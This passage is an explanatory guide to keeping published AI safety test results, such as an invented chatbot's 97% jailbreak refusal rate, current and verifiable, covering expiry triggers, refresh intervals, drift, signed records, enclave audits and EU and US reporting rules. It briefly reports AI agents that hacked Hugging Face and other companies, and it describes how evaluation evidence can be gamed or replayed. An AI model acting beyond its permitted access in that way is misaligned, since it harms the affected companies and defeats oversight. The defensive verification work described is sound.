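Suppose the chatbot's 97% comes from a test on 2 March (the dates here are new and invented) and the company tests once a month. Under the company's rule, a result expires after 30 days or when the model version changes, whichever comes first. The company replaces the model on 20 March, so the result expires that day instead of on 1 April.

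The page would have shown the old model's score for another 12 days if the 30-day limit had been the only rule. A company that never changed its model could show the 97% for years under the version rule alone, even as attackers found new jailbreaks.

### Time limits and events

Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, reviewed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. Only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time. They argue that an expiry condition should specify which changes invalidate a claim, which warning signs are enough to act on, and how much testing to repeat. Without such a condition, monitoring can detect a change but can't show whether the old result is still valid.

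They attach the trigger for a new test to the claim, not to the source of the change. This helps with the invented 97%, which could support three claims:

- "The chatbot refused 97% of the attempts on 2 March" never expires, because it describes a past event.
- "The chatbot in use refuses 97% of these attempts" expires when the company changes the model or its safeguards.
- "The chatbot refuses 97% of the attempts that attackers make now" also expires when a new kind of attack spreads.

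Most readers will take the page to be making the last claim, so the company needs triggers for all the events in this table.

| Event | Effect on the old result | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | It describes a model that users no longer get | Run the whole test again |
| Changed safeguards, such as a filter or system prompt | It may now be too high or too low | Compare the old and new settings, then decide how much to retest |
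| New attack | It covers only the older attacks | Add the attack to the test and run it |
| Saturated test | It no longer separates good systems from better ones | Switch to a harder test |

A test is saturated when most systems score close to the maximum. AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page, from a Stanford lab, lists "Saturation status: Yes" for a test of 100 blunt requests about severe harms, with results for 81 models. This label is useful because models with perfect scores on such a test can still fail at different rates. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

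When safeguards change, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, suggest measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs between the two versions. Suppose the company changes the system prompt and reruns its 1,000 jailbreak attempts. The old version complied with 30 of them, and the new one complies with 30 different ones. The score is still 97%, but 60 outcomes (6%) have changed, and someone should review them. This measure misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a harmful answer that has become more detailed, so Abbas and colleagues also recommend grading the answers.

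If nobody is sure whether a change matters, the result should expire. Aviation has a similar rule for the software tools that manufacturers use in certification. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that when a tool's working environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent, or the tool loses its approval. Zietsman wants AI governance documents, such as system prompts, to state which events end their validity, a time limit that applies regardless of events, and who must start the review. The same three details would suit test results. The person who must start the review is probably the easiest to forget, and without one an expired result can stay expired for months.

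A strict rule could require a full retest after an edit as small as a corrected comma in the system prompt. To avoid this, *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that each piece of evidence list the parts of the system it depends on, so that a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. Nobody has yet validated this specification in practice. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) recommends reusing task definitions and scoring rules after an update but collecting new evidence about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. This approach works well when a filter or search tool changes, but less well when the weights change, because nearly everything a chatbot does depends on them.

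Time limits are open to the opposite objection, that any number of days is arbitrary. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that age alone doesn't show how wrong a result is, because a new model may barely change the score on one task and greatly change it on another. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also describes evidence as decaying at different rates in different systems. These differences are a good reason not to copy another company's limit, but a limit is still worth having because it catches changes that nobody reports. The owner can choose it by estimating how often the system changes and how far it drifts.

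### How often the page is right about the version

Suppose a dashboard gets no notice of new versions and relies on regular refreshes. A refresh here means testing the version in use and showing the result, not just rebuilding the page with an old result.

Let λ be the average number of version changes per month and I the number of months between refreshes. If changes happen at random, the chance that the version is still the same t months after a refresh is e^(−λt). The average over the whole interval is the share of time that the page is right about the version:

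(1/I) ∫₀ᴵ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI)

In *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina derived this formula for copies of web pages. The table applies it to a model that changes once a month on average, which is roughly how often ChatGPT's default model changed between May and August 2026.

| Time between refreshes | Share of time the page is right | Chance it is right just before the next refresh |
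|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 5% |
| 1 month | 63% | 37% |
| 2 weeks | 80% | 63% |
| 1 week | 89% | 79% |
| 1 day | 98% | 97% |

A monthly refresh doesn't keep up with a model that changes once a month on average. Some months have two changes and others have none, and after each change the page is wrong until the next refresh.

The formula assumes that changes are independent and have a constant average rate (a Poisson process), that refreshes come at fixed intervals, and that new results appear immediately. If a result takes d months to reach the screen, the share is multiplied by e^(−λd). A three-day delay would cut the 63% to about 57%.

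To check the first assumption, Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 websites every day for four months in 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes fitted the Poisson model well. They couldn't study pages that changed several times a day, or pages that changed less than once in four months. They also warned that pages with a regular update schedule might not fit.

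AI developers may not fit either. If a developer released a new version on the first of every month, the result of a monthly test run on the second would stay current for almost the whole month, while the result of one run on the last day would stay current for about a day. A company that knows its provider's schedule should test just after each release. If it can also detect new versions, it can mark the old result as expired at once, so the page never shows it as current for the wrong model.

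A dashboard with many models has to divide its testing budget between them. Cho and Garcia-Molina give an example with five items that change 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times a day, and a budget of five refreshes a day. The plan that keeps the most entries correct refreshes four of the items between 1.14 and 1.36 times a day and never refreshes the fastest-changing one. Refreshing that item is mostly wasted effort, because it soon changes again.

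I would not use that plan for safety results, because the model that changes fastest may also be the one most people use. Cho and Garcia-Molina also considered the aim of reducing how long entries had been out of date. The best plan for that aim refreshed all five items at similar rates, from 0.84 to 1.09 times a day. That is a better starting point for a safety dashboard, though the owner should still test the riskiest systems more often. If the owner can't keep up with a model, they should mark its status as unknown on the page.

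### Drift without a recorded change

The refresh formula treats a result as right until the version changes and wrong afterwards. But a system's behaviour can also change when nobody has recorded a change to the system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) measured this in Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored nine categories, including delays, audio quality and the structure of the conversation, and the index is the average of the nine.

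Zhang and Esposito first had to separate changes in Zara from changes in the reviewers. A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague did. As a result, Zara's raw average stayed almost flat even though the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. A dashboard that uses an AI grader can have the same problem, so a new grader version should also make old results expire unless the owner regrades the old answers.

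They then modelled Zara's reliability as a random walk. Each week it moves up or down by an unpredictable amount with variance q. If P is the variance that remains just after the latest batch, the variance h weeks later is:

P + qh

The uncertainty is the square root of this, so it grows quickly at first and then more slowly. Zhang and Esposito estimated q from the movement that Zara's software releases didn't account for. The standard deviation of a week's movement was 0.086, which makes q about 0.0074. Without any further tests or releases, the uncertainty would grow as follows.

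| Weeks since the last batch | Forecast uncertainty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.30 |

The largest change around any software release was 0.20. The uncertainty reaches that size after about five weeks. After that, the company couldn't tell from its old results whether an equally large change had happened. The five-week estimate is very rough because it is based on only 14 batches, and the 95% interval for the drift rate gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

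A random walk also doesn't describe the index very well, because the index moved in a few steps. The largest was a rise of 0.34 between the batches of 21 May and 1 June. When Zhang and Esposito allowed for that step and for the software releases, the estimated drift fell to zero. The five weeks of data are therefore better treated as a warning about unexplained jumps than as a measured rate of decay.

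The May step is good evidence for a time limit as well as event triggers. The last production release was seven weeks earlier, so a rule that expired results only after a release would have missed the change. The cause could have been a setting outside the company's change log, an unannounced update by the model's provider or a different mix of candidates.

Another company shouldn't copy the five-week figure. Zhang and Esposito expect less unexplained movement in an agent that uses dated model snapshots and keeps its whole configuration under version control, and more in one whose model name can point to new versions. A change of 0.20 standard deviations on an interview index also has no fixed equivalent in percentage points on a jailbreak test. Jailbreak resistance may drift mostly downwards as attackers learn, whereas the random walk has no trend in either direction. Another company can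 still use the method if it has a series of comparable results from its own system.

### Choose a retest interval

With an estimate of q, the company can weigh the cost of testing against the cost of relying on an old result. Let c be the cost of one test and w the weekly cost of each unit of variance. If the company tests every h weeks, testing costs c/h per week. The variance grows from P to P + qh between tests, so its average is P + qh/2. The total weekly cost is:

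c/h + w(P + qh/2)

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to h is zero:

−c/h² + wq/2 = 0, which gives h = √(2c/(wq))

Suppose a test of the invented chatbot costs $500, its refusal rate typically drifts by half a percentage point a week, and each squared percentage point of uncertainty costs $250 a week. Then q is 0.25 and the best interval is √(1,000/62.5), or four weeks. If the drift were one percentage point a week, q would be 1 and the best interval would be two weeks.

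The formula matches the one in Zhang and Esposito's second proposition, where the loss weight is κ instead of w. It treats P as fixed, which is reasonable only when the test's sampling error is small compared with the drift between tests. In their full version, P rises as the interval gets longer, so the best interval is shorter than the simple formula gives. For the invented company, the best interval is 27 days instead of 28 if each test uses 1,000 attempts. With 100 attempts at the same price, it would be about 19 days.

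The hardest number to find is w. Zhang and Esposito had no figure for it or for the full cost of a batch, so they didn't calculate an optimal interval for Zara. The formula also assumes that an error of two points is four times as bad as an error of one. This may not suit a dashboard with a pass mark, because an error of half a point can matter a lot near the mark and hardly at all elsewhere. I'd treat the resulting interval as a rough guide and round it down for severe harms.

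Their first proposition is that a test can't reduce a company's losses from failures if the company would do the same thing whatever the test found. Before paying for more frequent tests, the owner should therefore decide what to do if a result is bad, such as returning to the previous model.

### Show the state and the date

An expiry rule protects readers only if the page shows when it applies. Four states are enough for most dashboards. In this table, the invented company counts a result as ageing from day 15.

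| State | When it applies | What the page shows |
|---|---|---|
| Current | The result is less than 15 days old and no expiry event has happened | "97%, tested 2 March", with a status colour |
| Ageing | The result is 15 to 29 days old and no expiry event has happened | The same, with "retest due by 1 April" |
| Expired | The result is 30 days old, or an expiry event has happened | "Expired 20 March: model replaced", in grey |
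| Unknown | There is no result, or nobody can confirm which version is in use | "No valid result", in grey |

"Expired" and "unknown" should be separate statuses because they need different fixes. The owner of an expired result has to run the test again, but when the status is unknown, someone may only need to find out which version is in use. An "ageing" status gives staff time to arrange a test before the result loses its colour.

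The program that chooses the state could apply these rules in order:

```
no result                              -> unknown
result is 30 days old or more          -> expired
an expiry event has happened           -> expired
version check failed or is overdue     -> unknown
result is 15 days old or more          -> ageing
otherwise                              -> current
```

On the invented page, the 97% result is current until 16 March, ageing from 17 March and expired from 20 March. If the company returned to the old model on 25 March with the same safeguards, the result would match the system again and could count as ageing until 1 April, when it would expire anyway.

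The reader's browser should calculate each result's age when the page opens and at regular intervals afterwards. If the server does this only when it builds the page, a failed build or an old cached copy could leave the status green long after the result expires. The browser can't detect a new model version by itself, so the page also needs the time of the last successful version check. If that check is overdue, the status should change to unknown.

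The dashboard should show green only when a valid result meets the pass mark, and never when the result is missing, expired or unknown. If a red status simply turned grey after 30 days, a company could remove the warning by not testing again, so the page should keep a note such as "failed its last test on 2 March" until the system passes a new test.

The as-of date should appear beside the figure, in the same text size. It should be a calendar date, though a live page can add "tested 18 days ago".

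None of the proposed expiry rules described here includes a test of whether readers notice a figure's age, so these display rules rest on reasoning. The closest evidence, from Dip and colleagues' warnings on wrong counts, is about AI agents. A company could test its own readers by showing two groups of staff the same expired result, with the date beside the figure for one group and at the bottom of the page for the other, and asking whether they would approve a product launch. If the better position raised the share who noticed from 40% to 70%, about 42 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

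### Date a combined score by its oldest part

A composite index combines several tests into one number, and those tests may have different dates. Suppose, with invented dates, that the Center for AI Safety ran five of the tests in its Risk Index on a model on 1 November and the sixth on 1 July. The index should be dated 1 July, the date of its oldest result, because every part is at least that recent. The average of the six dates would be misleading because it falls in mid-October, when the Center ran no tests, and the date of the calculation would be even more misleading.

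Each test makes up a sixth of the index, so if the July score is now wrong by 30 points, the index is wrong by five. All six tests also have to be run on the same model version, because an average that mixes versions doesn't describe any model a person could use.

This rule can seem harsh, because an index with many parts will often include an expired one. If each of six tests independently had a 10% chance of being expired, the chance that at least one had expired would be 47%. The page can reduce the problem by adding "five of six tests current" and listing the six dates. It shouldn't quietly drop the expired test from the average, since an average of the other five measures something different.

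A dashboard could also show how far the expired test could move the index. Suppose an expired test had contributed a score of 30 to Claude Opus 4.5's launch index of 33.6. With the other five scores unchanged, the index could now be anywhere from 28.6 to 45.3, depending on the new score. The real range is probably narrower, but this one avoids guessing a score that nobody has measured.

A rank should also expire whenever the dashboard adds or retests a model that could change the order, because a model's rank can change even when its score doesn't. Gemini 3 Pro was ninth when the Center for AI Safety launched the index, but it would fall to tenth if the center added a safer model. The page should give the number of models compared and the date of the comparison.

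## Prove that a record is genuine and recent

Suppose the invented company's database records that the chatbot refused 97% of jailbreak attempts in a test on 2 March. This entry proves very little to an outsider, because someone with access could have changed the score, entered a false date, or hidden a worse result from 30 March so that the page kept showing the older, better one.

Hashes and digital signatures make changes to a record detectable. A file's hash, or fingerprint, changes completely if anyone alters a single character. To sign a record, the company applies a private key, which only it holds, to the record's hash. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the company signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

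But the signature will still be valid in five years, so someone could show the record long after newer results exist. It also doesn't prove that the date is true, because the company wrote the date itself.

### Timestamps and challenges

An outside timestamp prevents back-dating, because a company that writes a record in April can't get a March timestamp for it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) sets out a protocol in which the company sends only the record's hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs everything and sends it back. The timestamp proves that the record existed by that time, but not that the 97% is correct, since the authority never sees the record.

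However, the company could get an April timestamp for a record from March. A timestamp therefore establishes only a record's minimum age, but a reader worried about stale results needs to know its maximum age.

An auditor can set a maximum age for a signature by sending the company an unpredictable number, called a nonce, to include in the data it signs. Nobody could have known the number in advance, so the company must have signed after the auditor sent it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, describes the general scheme. Nonces are the usual way to show that an attestation is recent, according to Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026) in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*. If an auditor sends a nonce at 09:00 and an authority timestamps the signed reply at 11:00,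 the company must have signed it within those two hours.

The test may still be much older than the signature. The IETF warns that a system can generate a value long before signing it. The invented company's server could answer a nonce on 6 April with the 97% from 2 March, and the signature would be new and valid. The nonce can date the test itself only if it affects what happens in the test. For example, it could determine which 1,000 prompts the company draws from a set of 20,000. The company couldn't have the right answers ready unless it had already run all 20,000 prompts.

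A static web page can't answer a separate challenge from each reader. One alternative is to send everyone a new shared identifier at regular intervals and include the latest one in each signed record. But an attacker who can tamper with these identifiers can keep everyone on an old one, so that old records still look current. For most public dashboards, it's simpler to put an expiry date in the signed record and have the reader's software check it.

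### Attacks that use old signed data

Software updates have a similar problem, since an old version of a program can have a valid signature and known security holes. The Update Framework, a specification for secure update systems, is designed to resist several attacks of this kind. The Update Framework's *Security* page defines them, and these three could affect a dashboard:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the user has already seen.
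- In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the files the user already has, so the user never learns about newer ones.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never current together, such as February's best score on one test and March's best score on another.

Under The Update Framework, each signed description of the available files has a version number and an expiry date. The user's software must reject a description that has expired or has a lower version number than the one it already trusts. An automated program also frequently signs a small file that identifies the newest version. This file expires quickly, so an attacker can't use an old copy for long.

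A dashboard can copy this design with two files, each signed with its own key. One is the result record, which expires a fixed time after the test (30 days here). The other is a short-lived statement of which record is the newest. The key for this statement has to stay on a connected computer, where an attacker could steal it. The attacker could then present an old record as the newest until that record expired, but couldn't create a false score of 99%.

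Automatic signing can also recreate the "Updated today" problem. If the program that builds the page gave an old result a new expiry date every morning, the result would never expire. The record's expiry date should therefore depend on the test date. The program that signs the short-lived statement should read the results database directly, because an exported copy may be old.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this regular signing the most controversial part of the framework because it addresses a "pretty narrow threat model". That objection is reasonable if deliberate attacks are the only concern, but the case for a short-lived statement is stronger for dashboards because a failed export or an old cached page can freeze one without any attacker.

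### A signed record on 6 April

In the earlier example, the invented company's failed export left the 2 March result on the page until a customer read it on 6 April. The version below assumes the company had used both files. Its values are invented, and the hash is shortened.

```
RESULT RECORD
number           9
system           example-co/support-bot-february
result           970 refusals in 1,000 graded attempts
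run log hash     4be1...70c9
run finished     2 March 2026, 11:00 UTC
issued           3 March 2026, 10:00 UTC
expires          1 April 2026, 11:00 UTC
signature        made with the result key

NEWEST-RECORD STATEMENT
newest record    9
issued           9 March 2026, 23:00 UTC
expires          11 March 2026, 23:00 UTC
signature        made with the daily key
```

The customer's software makes these checks at noon on 6 April:

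| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Does the run log match its hash? | Pass |
| Are both signatures valid? | Pass |
| Does an outside timestamp confirm that the record existed on 3 March? | Pass |
| Is the record number at least as high as any the customer has seen? | Pass, because this is the customer's first visit |
| Is it before the record's expiry time? | **Fail**, five days late |
| Is it before the statement's expiry time? | **Fail**, more than three weeks late |

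The record is genuine but too old. If it had been the only signed file, it would have passed every check until 1 April, even though the company had a newer result from 10 March. The newest-record statement would have exposed the failed export on the night of 11 March.

These checks need a reasonably accurate clock. They also need software that the company doesn't control, because a dishonest company could put code on its page that always displays "verified". Another organisation's dashboard could run the checks each time it copies a score.

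The two files can't protect readers from a company that lies about its own results. The company could hide a bad result it got on 9 March and sign a new statement each night, claiming that record 9 is still the newest.

### What public logs reveal

An append-only public log makes it harder for a company to remove or rewrite a result. The best-known examples hold the certificates that browsers use to check websites' identities. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how these logs work. The log's software hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one root hash remains, so any change to an old entry changes the root.

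Suppose a reader saves the root hash when the invented company's log has four results and returns when it has seven. The log's operator supplies one hash that covers the three new results. The reader's software combines it with the saved root and should get the new root. If the company had deleted or altered any of the first four results, the combined hash wouldn't match the new root. Proofs stay short in large logs. Showing that a particular entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes.

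The log's operator could show different versions to different readers, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a trusted third party. The dashboard's owner shouldn't run the log, and readers can compare the root hashes they receive.

A log can't reveal a result that nobody entered. For certificates, the plan is for browsers to reject any that aren't logged, which gives issuers a strong reason to log them. A dashboard's operators could also reject unlogged results, but this wouldn't expose hidden failures, because companies don't want to display their bad results anyway.

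Logging each run before it starts would help more, because an abandoned run would then leave an entry with no result. Each entry should include the run's number and the hashes of the model and the test. The company could still run the test privately first and log only the runs it expected to pass, so an outside tester should also use prompts that the company hasn't seen.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general design for logging signed statements, which could include test results. A dashboard's owner could use this design instead of adapting the certificate system.

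### Tests inside secure hardware

Signatures and logs show who made a claim and when, but the company could have signed a score without running the test. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can provide evidence that a particular program ran. An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The hardware encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what happens inside. The chip signs a hash of the software in the enclave with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, and an outsider can compare this hash with the hash of the approved software.

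Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design a safety test in which the developer keeps its model secret and the auditor keeps the questions secret. The protocol has three steps:

1. **Prepare the model.** If the model is too large, the enclave compresses it by storing its weights less precisely. The enclave then signs the hashes of the original and the compressed version.
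2. **Run the audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result, with an attestation, in a public log.
3. **Serve users.** Another enclave loads the model and shuts down if its hash doesn't match the audited one. Each answer comes with a signed statement that connects it to the model and the audit result.

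The third step connects the tested model to the one people use. A developer that did only the first two could get a genuine result for one model and serve another.

Schnabl and colleagues left defences against replaying old messages out of the published protocol, so its steps alone don't prove that a record is recent. The audit pseudocode signs the hashes of the model and test but not the score, although the accompanying text describes all three as linked. An implementation should add replay defences and sign the score too.

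A prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It used 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic answers. The compressed model scored 51.4% on general knowledge in the enclave, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. The preparation step can prove which model the compressed version came from, but the two versions' scores aren't interchangeable.

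The first two rows of this table are measurements from the prototype. The other two rows apply those measurements to a hypothetical test of 1,000 attempts with 500 tokens each.

| | Enclave on a CPU | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of the invented test | $29 | $13 | $0.60 |
| Time for the invented test | 3.1 days | 2.8 days | 41 minutes |

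Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first ratio matches their prices, but the second is the ratio of ordinary CPU cost to GPU cost. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because the model ran on a CPU, not because of the enclave's protection.

### Lower costs and larger models

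GPUs with built-in protection have removed most of the slowdown. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and the loss shrank with larger batches and inputs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests of a model with 229 billion parameters on the newer B200 GPUs. Protection slowed the model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Poorly configured software, or work with long inputs and short outputs, could raise the loss to 30–40%. Many safety tests use short answers, so a tester should measure the loss on the actual test. The figures also exclude the time taken to start the protected system and produce the attestation. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, but they compared the same machine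 with protection on and off.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the most advanced trial of a safety test that keeps both the model and the prompts secret. A 2024 pilot had used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The new trial tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 GPU. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private prompts on the same model.

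The trial still relied partly on Google's honesty. Google owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of the code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of under 5% from a 2023 Nvidia post and didn't measure their own. They found that the main bottleneck was now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

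As of late 2026, computing overhead is no longer a good reason to avoid secure hardware for a model that fits on one machine. Models that need many connected machines are harder, and Trask and colleagues leave them for future work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also a small model, several releases behind Gemini 4.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Attestation can't show that a test is useful. If the invented company's 1,000 prompts contained only old jailbreaks that every chatbot refuses, an enclave could prove that the chatbot scored 97%, but users would learn little about its safety. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that score grant applications. Attestation can show that the approved model and scoring rules produced a score, but not that either was any good.

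Bicakci also identifies a conflict of interest if the company keeps the list of approved hashes. The company can approve the wrong model and still pass the check, so an independent body should keep the list.

The proof also depends on the hardware. Researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave, and someone with a manufacturer's leaked key could forge attestations. The checking software should therefore reject chips whose security software is out of date.

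Even if the test is good and the hardware is sound, the company may have run the test ten times and logged only the best result. It may also serve users a different model outside the enclave. Logging each run before it starts reduces the first risk, and serving users from an enclave addresses the second.

### When an ordinary signed log is enough

The right level of proof depends on whom the reader has reason to distrust.

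| Main worry | Sufficient protection |
|---|---|
| A colleague changes a score by mistake | A signed log that the dashboard's editors can't alter |
| A cache or failed export keeps an old result on the page | Signed expiry dates and a newest-record statement |
| The company back-dates or deletes results | Outside timestamps and a public log |
| The company makes up scores or tests a different model | A test by an outsider, or secure hardware |

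For an internal dashboard, an ordinary signed log with expiry dates is usually enough. The staff already rely on the company to run the test, and their main risks are mistakes and data that stops updating. Secure hardware would add work without fixing a bad set of prompts or a broken grader.

The invented company's page is public, and a high score helps it win customers, so it needs somewhat more proof. It could timestamp each record and send the log's latest root hash to a few large customers every week. If the company later changed or deleted an old result, those customers could prove it. An enclave would be worth the trouble if a customer needed proof of which model ran but the company couldn't let an outsider handle the model.

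## Choose the reporting rules to hold a dashboard to

The invented company can prove when it tested its chatbot, but someone still has to decide how often it should test and who should see the results. Laws and developers' policies already specify both for some AI models, but these rules apply to reports, mostly about the largest models, and hardly mention dashboards. The closest reference is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025, which lists "public leaderboards" as one way to monitor a model after release but has no rule for dating their scores.

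A company that runs a chatbot on another developer's model will usually fall outside these rules. It can still adopt them, and its customers can ask it to.

The table compares the EU Code with two state laws and with developers' own policies. The text of California's law, SB 53, is in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), and New York's is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The last row is based on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

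| Rule | Version covered | Date required | When an update is due | Who can inspect the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | All versions that add to the model's systemic risk | Date of each change to the report | When something undermines the safety argument, and every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office. The public may get a summary |
| SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" frontier models | The model's release date | By the time of release, and every three months for internal use unless the developer sets another schedule | The public gets a summary. A state office gets the internal-use summaries in confidence |
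| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as SB 53, with a New York office |
| Developers' policies | Each developer decides | No common rule | Nine of twelve policies covered the timing of tests | Mostly whatever the developer publishes |

None of the dates in the third column is the date of a test, so a developer could provide all of them and readers still couldn't tell how old a result is. A dashboard that adopts one of these rules should add the as-of date of each result.

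### The EU Code of Practice

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

For each model, a signatory writes a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. These are large-scale risks from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. The signatory has to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

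- further training, new tools or more computing power per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
- new findings that cast doubt on the tests

These are close to the expiry events for the invented chatbot. The Code is strictest about deliberate changes. If such a change requires an update, the developer must finish the new assessment and report before putting the changed model on the market. A dashboard with the same rule would always have a new result ready when the changed model went live.

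The word "materially" is hard to apply because a developer may need to run a test to find out whether a change was big enough to require one, as with the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant. The Code partly solves this by having developers run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at set points in a model's life. Developers can define these points by time, computing power or the number of people with access. A bad result can lead to a full assessment.

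There is also a time limit. For its most capable models on the market, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update in three cases:

- the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model for every identified risk

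The first exception would be risky on a dashboard of jailbreak results, because new attacks can also make those results stale. Under the Code, a new attack that casts doubt on the old tests could still require an update, but only if the developer notices the attack. The time limit also leaves out an older model if the developer has more capable ones, even if millions of people still use it.

Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Signatories don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a report dated September may include a result from March. Anyone who copies that result to a dashboard should find and use the test date, not the date on the report's cover.

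Developers normally send the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it internally. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and take up to 15 business days to send the full one.

The Code has stricter rules for evidence than for dates. Signatories keep detailed descriptions of their tests, results and safeguards for at least ten years after the model's release, and the AI Office can ask for them. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five samples can easily miss grading errors, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is important. If a grader misjudged 5% of the answers, the chance that five random samples would include none of its mistakes is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With 100 samples, it would be 0.6%.

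The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive details.

The Code also affects dashboards run by outsiders. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, but they can normally delay publication of a finding for up to 30 business days. An outside tester's dashboard could therefore be six weeks behind what the tester and the developer already know.

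### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's powers. Through the AI Office, the Commission can request documents, get access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and a developer can also be fined for giving inaccurate information. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

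Access to the model is the AI Office's most useful power against stale results, because the office can test the version in use instead of relying on the developer's last report. It may not do this often, because the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where discussions aren't enough. Staffing may also limit testing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

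The first formal investigations could open as early as December 2026, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). They would concern AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies, so they may reveal little about how strictly the Commission treats an outdated report.

### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the National Law Review, the law's main publication duties are already in effect. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A system card counts if it contains the required information.

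Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot's ordinary refusal rate may have little to do with that, so a developer could comply with the law without publishing a figure like the invented 97%.

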